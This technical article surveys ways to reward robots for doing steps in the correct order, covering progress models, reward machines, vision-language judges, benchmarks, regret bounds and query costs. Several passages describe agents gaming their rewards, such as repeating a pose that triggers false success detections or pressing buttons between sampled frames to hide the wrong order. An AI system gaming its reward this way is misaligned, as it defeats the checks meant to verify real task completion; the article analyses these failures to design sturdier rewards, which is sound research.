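If picking up the shirt takes 10% of an average episode and flattening it takes 40%, a robot halfway through flattening has a progress of 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.3, however long it has taken. The researchers used these scores to give more weight to the useful parts of 200 hours of demonstrations. The robot then folded flattened shirts in 83% of trials and crumpled ones in 67%. When it copied all the demonstrations equally, it folded flattened shirts in 8% of trials and crumpled ones in none.

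This is strong evidence that progress scores can improve training, but weak evidence about step order. Chen and colleagues discarded demonstrations that lacked the complete sequence of subtasks or contained serious mistakes, such as a completely reversed motion. The model learned from rewound video what losing progress looks like, but a rewound press differs from two presses in the wrong order. A model trained only on correct sequences would probably treat any green press as the second stage.

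*SOLE-R1* carries memory from one moment to the next because its input includes its own previous progress score as well as the last K frames. The model writes out what has changed and what should come next, then gives a new score between −100 and 100, which is scaled and limited to a fixed range to produce the reward. Robots that started with random movements learned 24 of 40 unfamiliar tasks with no other reward. With each of the rival reward models, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, they learned fewer than 10.

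In principle, one number is enough memory for the two buttons. If the score rises after a red press and stays low after a green one, the model can use it to work out which button comes next. One number is not enough for "red and blue in either order, then green", because the score after one press may be the same whichever button the robot pressed. A previous score can also bias the next one, so the model sometimes trained without it. The training videos contained random deviations and reversed segments, from which a model can learn to recognise setbacks, but these differ from complete steps done in the wrong order.

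*ProcVLM* (Feng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) has the model write out the remaining actions before it estimates progress. If the robot has pressed green first, the model can in principle still list the red press as unfinished, as long as the frames it receives show what has happened. The progress labels give each subtask a share of the total based on its length, but limit how unequal the shares can be. Two subtasks of 150 and 50 frames get 62.5% and 37.5%, instead of 75% and 25%. Within each subtask, progress rises with the amount of visible change, so a robot that stands still makes almost no progress.

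### Who supplies the list of steps

Every ordered aggregator requires a list of the expected steps. For SARM, people marked the steps in 700 shirt-folding demonstrations, and a new task would need new annotations. *SARM2* (2026) reduces this work by classifying the robot's actions into 22 basic types that many tasks share. But these types don't specify the order that a particular instruction requires. A "press" type, for example, would cover both buttons.

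Feng and colleagues used vision-language models to divide 400,000 robot episodes (60 million frames) into subtasks. To reduce the effect of annotation errors in the final stage of training, they manually selected about 15,000 episodes whose divisions closely matched the video.

A language model can also write the list directly from an instruction. In *RM-VLM*, it produced a correct machine in 114 of 120 runs. The other six were malformed, an error that a program can often catch. However, the agents trained on expert-written machines, so these results do not show what happens to an agent when the machine is wrong. The instructions also stated the required order explicitly. An instruction such as "replace the cable" does not mention that the robot must test the cable before cutting it, so the language model would have to supply that step from its own knowledge.

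A well-formed list with a missing or misplaced step is more dangerous than a malformed one. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 114 methods, points out that a wrong decomposition produces a smooth score for the wrong procedure. If the list puts cutting before testing, the reward rises steadily as the robot cuts the live cable, and the curve doesn't reveal the mistake. Liang and colleagues also found that moment-by-moment scores tend to follow what looks like progress, so a smooth curve is weak evidence of actual progress even when the list is right.

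Detection also adds computation. Querying a large vision-language model on every frame during live training took too much compute, so *RM-VLM* instead trained a small classifier on the large model's labels.

### Why false detections persist

In a summed reward, a wrong clip score adds to the total once, and the next window is scored separately. An ordered aggregator carries the error forward. One false detection of a red press moves the machine to Red done for the rest of the episode, and the agent can then collect the full reward by pressing only green. ORCA has the same weakness because C never decreases.

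Suppose the detector wrongly reports a red press in 1% of windows, and the errors are independent. Over 200 windows, the probability of at least one false detection is

1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 0.87

To reduce this to 1%, the error rate would have to be about 1 in 20,000.

Neighbouring windows share most of their frames, so errors tend to come in runs. If 200 overlapping windows behaved like 12 independent ones, the probability would be about 11%. But training can make errors more common, because an agent rewarded for a pose that triggers a false detection learns to repeat that pose. The robot that Gumbsch and colleagues trained to fit a nut onto a peg exploited false detections of success in this way. Error rates measured on ordinary footage may therefore be too low.

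Under the strict reading, a false green detection in Start also ends a correct episode. If the robot finishes touching the red button at frame 55, about 40 windows come before the machine can move to Red done. If each window has an independent 1% chance of error, a third of correct episodes would fail at this stage. The detector can also miss steps. If it recognises each step 95% of the time, only 60% of correct ten-step episodes get credit for every step.

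One remedy is to stop treating the machine's state as certain. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024) keeps a belief, which is a probability for each state, and updates it after every observation. Suppose a red press is under way in 2% of windows, and the detector reports 90% of real presses and 1% of windows without one. After a single detection in Start, the probability that the robot has really pressed red is

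(0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.01) ≈ 0.65

so the belief moves about two thirds of the way to Red done.

The reward has to depend on the belief too. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) averages the reward over all the moves the machine might have made, weighted by their probabilities. *RM-VLM* uses the change in the total reward the agent has probably earned so far. If later evidence makes it less likely that a step happened, the agent loses the reward for that step.

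The belief in *RM-VLM* also accounts for what is physically possible. If a drawer must be unlocked before it can open, a false report of an open drawer cannot move the machine past the unlocking step. On a task of opening a drawer and a window, using the belief raised success from 59% to 98%. In the grid world, with 2% of labels flipped at random, agents that took every label as correct succeeded on 55% of episodes with six objects, compared with 79% for agents that used the belief. On a task with forbidden objects, the rates were 70% and 85%.

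The belief update handles random flips most easily because it treats each observation as separate evidence. In the red button example, each further detection multiplies the probability that red is still to come by about 0.35. After three detections in a row, the belief in Red done is 96%, even if all three come from the same misleading shadow in overlapping windows. VICtoR would recover as soon as the shadow had gone because it estimates the stage from each image separately, but for the same reason it cannot keep a record of a real press that left no visible trace.

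## Asking a vision-language model to judge the whole episode

An ordered aggregator commits to each detection as it arrives, so a single false red press can cause errors for the rest of the episode. An episode-level judge instead receives the instruction and frames from the whole attempt, and returns one verdict or grade after the episode ends. It needs no handwritten list of steps or detection threshold, and its verdict can depend on how events far apart in the episode relate to each other. The best judges are now good at recognising whether a robot finished its task. There is less evidence that they can enforce step order, partly because the main tests do not isolate episodes with the right steps in the wrong order.

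### From sampled frames to one probability

Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, trained an open judge for robot videos and released it in October 2026. For each episode, the program takes ten evenly spaced frames from the main camera, including the first and the last, and adds the final frame from any other camera. The prompt gives the instruction and explains that the frames are in chronological order. The model doesn't write an answer. It gives one score to the word "true" and another to the word "false", and the program converts the two scores into a probability of success:

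p = e^(z_true/T) / (e^(z_true/T) + e^(z_false/T))

Here z_true and z_false are the two scores after a small fixed correction. T is a constant, 0.9, that Chen fitted on separate data to make the probabilities more accurate. If the two scores are equal, p is 0.5. If "true" scores 2 points higher, p is about 0.90.

Chen measured how often the judge gave a randomly chosen success a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure. It did so 99.3% of the time on 268 episodes from a type of robot it had trained on, and 89.0% on 459 episodes from unfamiliar labs and robots. With only the final frame, the second figure fell to 77.6%. Guessing would give 50%, so the final frame alone often reveals the outcome, but earlier frames help too.

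The judge counts a dropped object, a wrong placement, an unfinished attempt and the wrong task as failures. This list doesn't include doing the steps in the wrong order, although a judge that applies the instruction literally could still reject it. Chen also created extra failures for training by cutting successful episodes short and by pairing episodes with the wrong instruction. A shortened episode lacks a step, and a mismatched instruction usually names different objects or actions, so the model could learn to reject both without using the order of the steps. To teach order, an engineer could pair a video of a robot pressing the red button and then the green one with the instruction "press the green button, then the red button".

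Even a model that judged order perfectly would need frames that show the steps. In the two-button episode, the ten frames include frame 45, one frame before the gripper touches the red button, and frame 156, one frame after it leaves the green button, so the model sees neither contact.

Models also overlook brief events that the sampled frames show. *Moment-Video* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 questions whose answers depend on a short event, such as a ball changing direction. The researchers timed the decisive events in 300 of the videos, and 88% lasted a second or less. The best of 34 models answered 39.6% correctly, counting a multiple-choice answer only if the model picked it however the options were arranged. Sampling more frames helped some models, but when people checked a subset of the questions, they found many errors where the sampled frames were sufficient to answer.

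### A separate score for order

A judge can also receive the list of steps and grade their order separately. Deria, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *WorldGuide*, used such a judge to evaluate AI-generated videos of procedures such as cooking and paper folding. The judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, receives the complete video, the goal and, on their main benchmark, the steps in order. It reports the percentage of steps whose goals the video visibly achieves (plan accuracy), whether the final scene shows the finished task, how many steps the video repeats needlessly, and an order score:

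order score = 100 × (steps done after their prerequisites) / (steps done)

If no step is done, the order score is 0. The table shows two of these measures for the buttons, assuming the judge treats pressing red as a prerequisite for pressing green.

| Episode | Plan accuracy | Order score |
|---|---|---|
| Red, green (correct) | 100 | 100 |
| Green, red | 100 | 50 |
| Red only | 50 | 100 |
| Green only | 50 | 0 |
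| No press | 0 | 0 |

Only the correct episode scores 100 on both measures. Either measure alone would also give 100 to a failed episode. Testing the final scene doesn't help here, because the buttons spring back.

The order score is an average over steps, so one serious mistake may lower it only slightly. If a robot does ten steps but swaps a safety check with the action that should follow it, only one step, the action, comes before its prerequisite, so the order score is 90. A reward for a dangerous task would have to treat any score below 100 as a failure.

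The word "prerequisite" causes another problem. The prompt tells the judge to accept valid reorderings of independent steps, which makes sense for a recipe where the cook can chop the onion or the carrot first. But a robot can physically press the green button without first pressing the red one, or cut a cable without testing it. A judge could reasonably treat these steps as independent and give the wrong order full marks. To prevent this, the engineer has to list the steps and specify which ones must come before which others.

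The order score needs to be read alongside plan accuracy, because the results show that a system can score high on order while failing most of the task. On a second benchmark, which covers block building and paper folding, the video generator MAGI-1 had an order score of 75, although its videos achieved only 7% of the required subgoals. Deria and colleagues' system had an order score of 92 on the main benchmark but completed only a third of the tasks. Most of the other systems on the main benchmark generated one clip for each listed step, in the listed order, so few of its videos deliberately test whether the score detects a wrong order.

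Four people also rated 162 of the videos from 1 to 5, and the same two systems ranked highest in their ratings and in the judge's task-success scores. But each rating combined step order, completeness and the final result, so the ratings can't be used to check the order score separately.

### Reliable final scores and missed setbacks

The broadest comparison of evaluators for robot videos is RRM-Bench-1K, which Liang and colleagues released with their survey in November 2026. It tests 27 evaluators, including general-purpose models and models built to score robots, on 1,117 videos of real robots attempting 52 tasks. The robots ran learned policies, so the failures occurred naturally. Annotators marked when each part of a task was achieved or lost, and a program turned these marks into a reference score that rises and falls over the episode.

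Liang and colleagues selected videos for four test suites:

- The robot makes the right motion without the required effect, such as wiping with an empty gripper.
- The robot breaks a constraint in the instruction, for example by using the wrong object.
- The robot achieves something and later loses it.
- The camera does not show the decisive evidence.

One method of querying the general-purpose models, called Sequence, supplies one frame per second from the whole video, and the model gives each frame a completion value from 0 to 100. The last value is the judgment of the whole episode, and the changes between values are the moment-by-moment score.

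The final scores worked well for identifying the most complete episode. Liang and colleagues tested this on 28 tasks in which some episodes got further than others. The episode that GPT-6.1 Sol scored highest at the end was the most complete in 85% of cases, compared with 44% for a random choice. Three other evaluators reached at least 75%.

The moment-by-moment scores were much worse at registering setbacks. The reference score changed 17,381 times between one second and the next, and 1,702 of these changes were falls. To measure how well an evaluator detects them, Liang and colleagues combine its precision P (the share of its predicted falls that are real) and its recall R (the share of real falls that it predicts):

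falling F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A perfect evaluator would score 1, and the best single-camera result was 0.37, from GPT-6.1 Sol. Its precision was 0.74 and its recall 0.24, so most of the falls it predicted were real, but it missed about three quarters of the setbacks.

| Evaluator | Picks the most complete episode | Falling F1, all videos | Falling F1, broken constraints | Agreement with frame order |
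|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 85% | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82% | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| Flora-Rewarder | 75% | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.92 |
| Jev 1.14 | 75% | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.91 |
| TOPReward | 38% | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| A clock that ignores the video | 44% (chance) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

Asking GPT-6.1 Sol about two neighbouring frames at a time raised its recall to 0.36 but lowered its precision to 0.33. Showing it the two moments from three camera angles helped more, raising its F1 for falling from 0.35 to 0.51 on 205 clips.

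The evaluators did worst on broken constraints. Putting an object in the wrong place looks like progress unless the model checks the place against the instruction, whereas a drop looks like a setback. With Sequence queries, the general-purpose models detected 12% to 39% of the falls in progress that followed a drop or a failed release, but at most 6% of those that followed placing an object at the wrong destination. In one video, the robot releases a product into the wrong basket, and Claude Opus 5.5's score rises to full completion.

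This suite is the closest the benchmark comes to a test of step order, but it mixes wrong objects, wrong destinations, omitted items and violated prerequisites. Liang and colleagues sort all 1,702 falls by cause: failed attempts, drops and failed releases, wrong destinations, actions without effect, and lost achievements. They have no separate category for a step done too early. If the reference gives no credit for an early step, it stays flat at that moment, and the test skips flat moments. A low score on this suite is therefore a reason for concern about step order, but it doesn't measure how well a judge detects steps done out of order.

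Final scores reflected broken constraints better. Liang and colleagues counted how many of 34 failed episodes from the first two suites received a final score as high as the median completed episode of the same task. Only 3% did with Flora-Rewarder and 6% with GPT-6.1 Sol, but 72% did with VLAC-8B. However, a judge can do very well on this test and still accept green-then-red, because a product in the wrong basket is usually still there in the last frame, while two buttons pressed in the wrong order leave no such evidence.

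*Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) provides another set of naturally occurring mistakes in 3,156 robot episodes with frame-by-frame error labels. The errors include empty grasps and dropped objects, and every episode ends in success. These errors are also setbacks rather than well-executed steps that come too soon.

### Why agreement with frame order proves little

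The last column of the table shows a common measure of progress models called value-order correlation. It is the correlation between the times of the frames and the scores that the model gives them:

VOC = corr((1, 2, …, n), (s_1, s_2, …, s_n))

A value of 1 means that the scores rise in step with time, and 0 means that they have no linear relation to it. Researchers usually calculate it on successful demonstrations, where the robot gets closer to its goal over time.

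The measure is associated with GVL, a method that shows a vision-language model the frames of a video in shuffled order. The model estimates how complete the task is in each frame, taking the first frame as 0%, and the program then puts the estimates back in chronological order. Shuffling prevents the model from giving frames higher scores just because they come later in the prompt. If the scores still rise in chronological order, the model must be using signs of progress in the images.

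The correlation doesn't test whether those signs are the right ones, because any score that rises steadily with time also gets a high correlation. The clock in the table, which doesn't use the video, has a correlation of 1.00, higher than all the evaluators. Yet it detects no setbacks and picks the most complete episode no more often than chance. RoboReward, a model trained to grade robot episodes, has a correlation of 0.81 but the lowest falling F1 of the specialised evaluators, 0.07. GVL, running on Gemini 3.8 Flash, has a correlation of 0.79 and a falling F1 of 0.24.

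For the same reason, a score that rises by the same amount in every frame has a correlation of 1 whether the episode is green-then-red or red-then-green.

A better test uses episodes in which time and progress diverge. Liang and colleagues had 131 episodes that included a setback or ended unfinished. For 17 of the 27 evaluators, the scores followed elapsed time more closely than the true state of the task on most of these episodes. GPT-6.1 Sol's scores did so on only 39% of them.

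### When the frames do not settle the order

The ten frames a judge receives may show that both buttons were pressed but not which was pressed first. *EvOrderBench* (Feng, Li and colleagues, November 2026) tests whether models can recognise such cases. Models must say which of two actions happened first in a real video, and can answer "unclear".

It contains 579 families of questions. Within each family, the video and question stay the same and only the frames change. In one family, a lamp is off and a notebook is closed at the start, and someone turns on the lamp and opens the notebook by the end. One set of four frames includes the moments in between, which show the order of the two actions. Another set of four shows only the beginning and end. Two sets of six frames extend this uninformative set, one with the missing moments and the other with more frames from the beginning and end. Each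 informative set has the same number of frames as an uninformative one, so input length cannot explain a difference in the answers.

The prompt tells the model to choose an order only if the frames establish it. The table shows how often six of the models gave the right order when the frames established it, and how often they correctly answered "unclear" when the frames did not.

| Model | Right order | "Unclear", neither action shown | "Unclear", one action shown | "Unclear", both shown but not their order |
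|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-V4.7 | 94% | 50% | 2% | 17% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 89% | 74% | 7% | 24% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking | 93% | 80% | 52% | 70% |
| Qwen3.8-27B (Thinking) | 95% | 92% | 82% | 80% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97% | 98% | 92% | 88% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 98% | 100% | 96% | 96% |

The first four models are open and the last two are closed. The best open models order events almost as well as the closed ones. But across all inputs that left the order unclear, the best open model withheld an answer 83% of the time, compared with at least 91% for each of the three closed models in the study. MiniCPM-V4.7 did so only 22% of the time, although it was among the best at ordering. A test that forced the models to choose an order would have hidden this difference.

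Models often named an order after seeing only one of the actions, and most of them tended to put that action first. This error matters for the buttons because a press leaves no trace. A judge with this tendency accepts the episode if the sampled frames show only the red press and rejects it if they show only the green press, regardless of the order in which the robot pressed them.

Reasoning before answering helped a good deal. When one action was visible, the rate of correct "unclear" answers was 46 points higher in Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking, the version of the model that reasons first. But reasoning also often led models to infer that an action had come first because the first frame already showed its result, although the action might have happened before the recording began. The open reasoning models correctly withheld an answer on only 11% to 57% of such questions, compared with 80% to 94%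 for the closed ones. A model judging a robot could make the same mistake if a lamp is still lit from an earlier attempt.

Stricter wording alone did not solve the problem. The most explicit prompt that Feng and colleagues tried raised Gemma 4's correct "unclear" answers from 68% to 95%, but the model's ordering accuracy fell from 57% to 19% because it answered "unclear" more readily overall.

These results are encouraging for closed models. GPT-4o, which did worse on ViSTa as sequences grew longer, is from a much earlier generation. But each EvOrderBench question covers only two actions, and a ten-step instruction has nine neighbouring pairs to check. A judge that got each pair right 97.7% of the time, as GPT-6.1 Sol did here, would get all nine right 81% of the time if its errors were independent. At 95% per pair, that would fall to 63%. The EvOrderBench questions are also directly about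 order, whereas a judge like RoboJev receives a general question about success.

### A judge that must always answer

Most judges cannot answer "unclear". RoboJev always returns a probability, and none of the evaluators in RRM-Bench-1K could report that the evidence was insufficient. Liang and colleagues asked seven general-purpose models to compare neighbouring frames from views that showed nothing of the task. Six of them reported progress on 55% to 99% of the changes, partly because the prompt allowed only "closer" or "further".

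The effect on a reward is easy to calculate. Suppose the frames settle the order in a share q of episodes, and the judge is right about those with probability a. In the remaining episodes it guesses, and approves with probability g whatever the order. The approval rates are then

right order: qa + (1 − q)g

wrong order: q(1 − a) + (1 − q)g

and the difference between them is q(2a − 1). With a = 0.95, the right order leads by 0.90 if the frames always settle the question, but by only 0.36 if they do so in 40% of episodes. The guesses add noise and narrow the lead without reversing it. Even the smaller lead is more than a third of the maximum reward, whereas reordering the presses could change the summed reward by at most 1.6%.

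This calculation assumes that the agent cannot influence q, but during training it might. If the judge approves 80% of the episodes whose frames don't show the order of the presses, a green-then-red episode receives an average reward of 0.80 when the frames miss the presses and 0.05 when they show them. The agent can then increase its reward by pressing quickly or between sampled frames, and even spacing makes the sampling times predictable. Sampling at random times would make this harder.

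If the judge can answer "unclear", the engineer can withhold the reward in those cases, so hiding the presses no longer earns reward. But correct episodes also go unrewarded when the frames miss a press. It is better to fetch more frames from the gaps between the existing ones and ask again. In EvOrderBench, models that had correctly answered "unclear" usually gave the right order once they received the missing moments, while extra pictures of the beginning and end made little difference.

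An engineer could also treat a probability near 0.5 as "unclear", if the probabilities are accurate. RoboJev's were off by about 3 percentage points on average for the familiar type of robot, and by about 15 for unfamiliar labs and robots. One person who labelled 200 videos from the robotics community for Chen's tests could not determine the outcome of 65. Chen left those out of the accuracy figures, but a judge used for training would have to score episodes like them.

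### What shuffling the frames can show

Researchers often test whether a model uses frame order by shuffling the frames and measuring how much its accuracy drops. If the question can be answered from the frames in any order, a small drop doesn't prove that the model ignores order.

Luo, Prabhu and colleagues (2026), in *RiskCueBench*, show how easily this condition fails. Models watch the moments before a possible car crash, arson attack, ship collision or violent protest and predict whether there is danger. The benchmark then shuffles the frames, swaps the two halves of the video or plays it backwards, and averages the size of the change in F1 over the three alterations:

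TRD = (|F1 − F1_shuffled| + |F1 − F1_swapped| + |F1 − F1_reversed|) / 3

A result near zero means changing the order made little difference overall. But Luo and colleagues found that models generally did about as well with only the last frame as with the full video, because the signs of danger are clearest just before the incident. Shuffled clips still include that frame. The clips are also short. Those leading up to a car crash average 1.4 seconds, and the models receive one frame per second, so there is often almost nothing to shuffle.

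Luan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ORDO*, define when a question really requires order. Let M be the collection of frames in a video without their sequence. To tell label c from label c′, a model needs order if

P(M | c) = P(M | c′)

which means that any given collection of frames is equally likely under both labels. Looking at the frames without their order then gives no information about which label is right, so no model can beat the strategy of always choosing the more common one.

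The resting robot satisfies this condition exactly. Red-then-green and green-then-red contain the same frames in a different sequence, so a judge that ignores order must give both the same verdict. Putting a cup into a drawer and then closing the drawer does not, because the final frames can show whether the cup went in. A judge could be just as accurate on shuffled videos of that task and still be able to tell which button was pressed first.

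TimeBlind, a benchmark that pairs nearly identical videos, comes closer to testing order itself. A model gets credit only if it answers two questions correctly about both videos in a pair, so guessing succeeds 6% of the time. Luan and colleagues report that Qwen3.5-9B succeeded on 25% of the pairs, and on 43% after training on synthetic clips built to require order. When the frames were shuffled, all the versions they tested fell to between 4% and 11%. This drop does show that the models had been using order. These are small open models, so the scores are weak evidence about the best current judges.

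The size of the drop also depends on the starting accuracy, because a model that starts lower has less room to fall. On TOMATO, another motion benchmark, shuffling lowered the original Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy from 32% to 23% and the retrained version's from 55% to 26%.

A drop might also occur because shuffled video looks unnatural and confuses the model in other ways. A more informative test changes the order so that the correct answer changes too. Luan and colleagues reversed videos so that, for example, a car speeding up became a car slowing down. The retrained Qwen3.5-9B chose the opposite answer in 55% of these cases, compared with 20% for the original model.

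Swapping the halves of the two-button video turns red-then-green into green-then-red without any new footage. If the robot rests between presses, the cut leaves no visible jump. A judge that enforces the instruction should approve the original and reject the swapped version. If it approves both, its verdict does not depend on the order of the presses, even if it scores well on other tests.

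## What it costs to learn from a score for the whole episode

An episode-level judge can reward the right order of steps, but its single score gives an agent much less to learn from than a stream of clip scores. In the two-button episode, the agent picks an action at each of 200 frames. If the judge rejects the episode, the score does not show whether the arm pressed green too early or missed the red button by a centimetre. Working out which actions caused a reward is known as credit assignment.

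REINFORCE, a basic training method, does little to identify which actions earned the reward. After each episode, it makes every action in that episode more likely, in proportion to the total reward. A pointless detour in a successful episode is therefore reinforced as much as the action that earned the reward, and the agent learns to favour the useful action over the detour only after many episodes. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, point out that the number of episodes needed can grow exponentially with their length if the agent rarely finds good behaviour by chance.

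Suppose a robot can already do each of ten steps but does them in a random order, and it gets a reward only when the whole episode is correct. There are 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders, so the robot needs that many episodes on average to get its first reward. If it were instead rewarded for each correct step as it came, it would need about 10 episodes to find the first step, 9 to find the second, and so on, for a total of about 55, assuming it remembers a step after one success.

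### What theory says about one score per episode

Efroni and colleagues prove that an agent can learn efficiently from one score per episode if the score is a sum. Their setting has S states, A actions and H actions per episode. Each pair of state and action has its own average reward, r(s, a), between 0 and 1. After an episode the agent knows which pairs it visited, but it receives only the total:

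score = sum over all pairs of n(s, a) r(s, a) + noise

where n(s, a) is the number of visits to the pair. Each episode therefore supplies one equation. If two red presses and one green press score 1.4, and one of each scores 0.9, then a red press must be worth 0.5 and a green press 0.4. The method of least squares does the same with many noisy scores.

Efroni and colleagues measure the cost of learning by the regret, which is the total reward that the agent loses over K episodes compared with the best policy. If the agent knows in advance how its actions change the state, they prove a bound of

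Õ(S A H √K)

where Õ means that the formula leaves out constants and logarithms. The algorithm behind this bound takes too much computation to be practical. For a practical one that also has to learn how actions change the state, the bound is

Õ(S² A^(3/2) H^(3/2) √K)

Both bounds grow with √K, so the average loss per episode shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, and halving it takes four times as many episodes. Doubling the number of states quadruples the second bound, so the same guarantee on the average loss takes 16 times as many episodes.

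Treating the episode score as a sum of per-step rewards brings back the original problem with step order. Red-then-green and green-then-red contain the same state-action pairs equally often, unless the state records which button the robot has already pressed. If a judge scores the first order 1 and the second 0, no set of rewards can fit both scores, and least squares predicts 0.5 for each. Adding a memory bit that records the first red press fixes this, but it doubles the number of states, S.

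Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, allow scores that are not sums. The agent receives a single yes or no at the end of an episode τ, and the probability of a yes is

1 / (1 + e^(−w·φ(τ)))

Here φ(τ) is a list of d numbers, or features, that describe the whole episode, and w is a list of weights that the agent has to learn. One of the features could be "red came before green", so this model can express step order. However, the agent must know the features in advance, so somebody has to think of that one. The regret over N episodes is at most

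Õ( [H √((H + S) S A) + H² + √(κd) (d³ + B^(3/2))] √N + (H + S) H S A )

where B is a known limit on the length of w. With a reward after every action, the best achievable rate is √(H S A N). For 10 states, 4 actions and 200 frames, the number in front of √N is about 89 with a reward after every action. With one label per episode, the first two terms alone come to about 58,000. These are worst-case guarantees without their constants, so the ratio is not a forecast for any particular robot.

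The remaining symbol, κ, measures how flat the probability curve can get. When the answer is almost certain to be yes or no, a small change in w hardly changes the probability, so each answer gives little information about w. If a judge approves the right order 95% of the time and the wrong one 5% of the time, κ is about 21. At 99% and 1%, it is about 101. The bound therefore gets worse as the judge gets more reliable, but it is only an upper limit, so this does not show that a reliable judge slows learning.

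Finding the best policy under this model may also take too much computation. Chatterji and colleagues give an efficient algorithm, but it requires features that are sums of one term per frame. The terms can depend on the frame number, so the features can favour red early and green late. But unless the state again records the red press, they cannot express "red before green" when the timing varies, because a green press at frame 100 is right if red came at frame 40 and wrong if red comes at frame 160.

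Later work asks how much more feedback would help. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends learning from a single outcome to a much wider class of problems, but also proves that it is not always equivalent to feedback after every action. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (2025) divides an episode into m segments and gives feedback on each. With yes-or-no answers, the regret depends on

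e^(H r_max / 2m)

where r_max is the largest reward for one action. If H r_max is 10, this factor is about 148 for one segment and 2.7 for five. If the feedback is instead the sum of the rewards in each segment, more segments barely help. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (2026) finds the same contrast in simulations with 1 to 24 segments. Under yes-or-no feedback, segments of equal length worked best, and a single very long one did particular harm. An engineer whose judge returns only a verdict therefore has good reason to ask for it several times per episode, at even intervals.

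### A policy that cannot tell which step is due

Even a perfect judge cannot teach the right order to a policy that receives only the current picture, if the arm returns to the same resting pose after each press. The policy then chooses red with the same probability p before both presses, and green otherwise, so

P(red, then green) = p(1 − p) ≤ 1/4

The best policy of this kind chooses each press at random with equal probability and gets the order right in a quarter of episodes, however long it trains. With n different steps that all start from the same pose, the limit is (1/n)^n, which is 1 in 27 for three steps and 1 in 3,125 for five. An engineer who sees the success rate stay at 25% might well mistake this limit for a fault in the judge.

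Giving the policy the last 16 frames doesn't help if the rest lasts longer than that. Giving it the frame number helps if the robot works at a steady pace, because the policy can press red before frame 100 and green after it. This fails if the first press takes longer than usual. Chatterji and colleagues let the policy use the entire history of the episode, and note that the best policy may need it. An engineer can also give the policy a compact memory, such as the current state of a reward machine, or use a recurrent network, which carries its own memory from frame to frame. But the recurrent network has to use the same single score to learn what to remember, which makes credit assignment harder.

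The limit of 1/4 assumes that the arm always rests in the same pose. A policy without memory could get around the limit by parking the arm slightly further to the right after pressing red. The arm's position would then show that the first press had happened.

### Paying for each rise in the score

The judge does not have to wait until the end. Let F(t) be its score for the first t frames, with F(0) = 0, and pay the agent

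r_t = F(t) − F(t−1)

at each frame. As in *MineDojo*'s variant that pays for changes, the intermediate terms cancel. The payments add up to F(T), which covers the whole episode instead of only the final window. If the judge's final score distinguishes the two orders, so does the total.

Suppose the judge's score rises to 0.5 once the robot has pressed red and to 1 once it has pressed green after that. Pressing red then green earns 0.5 at around frame 50 and another 0.5 at around frame 150. Pressing red twice earns 0.5 in total, and waiting earns nothing. Pressing green then red earns 0.5 for the red press under the loose reading of the instruction and nothing under the strict one.

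Discounting makes the cancellation inexact, which an agent can exploit. If the score rises by 0.5 at frame 50 and falls back at frame 150, the final score is 0. But with γ = 0.99, the agent gains 0.5 × 0.61 for the rise and loses only 0.5 × 0.22 for the fall, a net gain of about 0.19. Using γF(t) − F(t−1) as the reward removes this gain, because the discounted rewards then add up to exactly γ^T F(T).

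The judge also has to give unfinished episodes sensible scores. RoboJev learned to classify truncated successful episodes as failures, so its probability might stay near zero until the last step. All the reward would then arrive at the end, which would help the agent no more than a single score for the whole episode. Random errors in the scores can also easily hide which frame earned the reward. If each score is typically off by 0.02, the difference between two scores is typically off by about 0.03, while the average reward per frame over 200 frames is only 0.005. These errors cancel only when the rewards are added up over the episode.

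### What the extra calls cost

Scoring every prefix of a 200-frame episode takes 200 calls to the model. If each call reads its prefix in full, the number of frames it processes is

1 + 2 + … + 200 = 200 × 201 / 2 = 20,100

Scoring a 200-frame episode once, at the end, takes one call and 200 frames. Scoring an episode of T frames m times at even intervals takes m calls and about T(m + 1)/2 frames, so scoring the 200-frame episode every 10 frames takes 20 calls and 2,100 frames. The rewards still add up to F(T). Each reward covers 10 actions, which is less precise than a reward for each action but far more precise than a single reward for all 200.

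Caching also reduces the cost. Each prefix begins with the previous one, so a provider can store the processed frames and charge less to reuse them. Google Cloud's *context cache overview* gives a 90% discount on stored tokens, the units in which models process text and images. Google requires at least 4,096 shared tokens for current Flash models, the smaller and cheaper members of its Gemini family. Google's *Media resolution* puts a video frame at 70 tokens by default for Gemini 3 and Gemini 4, and at 280 in high resolution. At 70 tokens per frame, the discount begins at 59 shared frames.

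Google charges $0.75 per million input tokens for Gemini 3.7 Flash, or $0.075 per million if the tokens are stored. Both prices double in January 2027. The table shows the cost of the video input for one two-button episode and for a training run of 5,000 episodes.

| When the judge gives a score | Calls | Frames read | Input tokens | Cost per episode | Cost of 5,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
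| Once, at the end | 1 | 200 | 14,000 | $0.01 | $53 |
| Every 10 frames, with caching | 20 | 2,100 | 147,000 | $0.03 | $138 |
| Every 10 frames | 20 | 2,100 | 147,000 | $0.11 | $551 |
| Every frame, with caching | 200 | 20,100 | 1,407,000 | $0.20 | $979 |
| Every frame | 200 | 20,100 | 1,407,000 | $1.06 | $5,276 |

The rows with caching apply only if each request starts with exactly the same tokens as the one before and the provider still has them cached. Sending the frames as separate images would cost more, since each image takes 1,120 tokens by default and 280 at the lowest setting.

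The table leaves out the cost of the model's output, which is $3.75 per million tokens. If the model reasons for 500 tokens before each score, 200 calls add about $0.38 per episode and 20 calls add about $0.04. With caching and a check every 10 frames, the reasoning costs more than the video.

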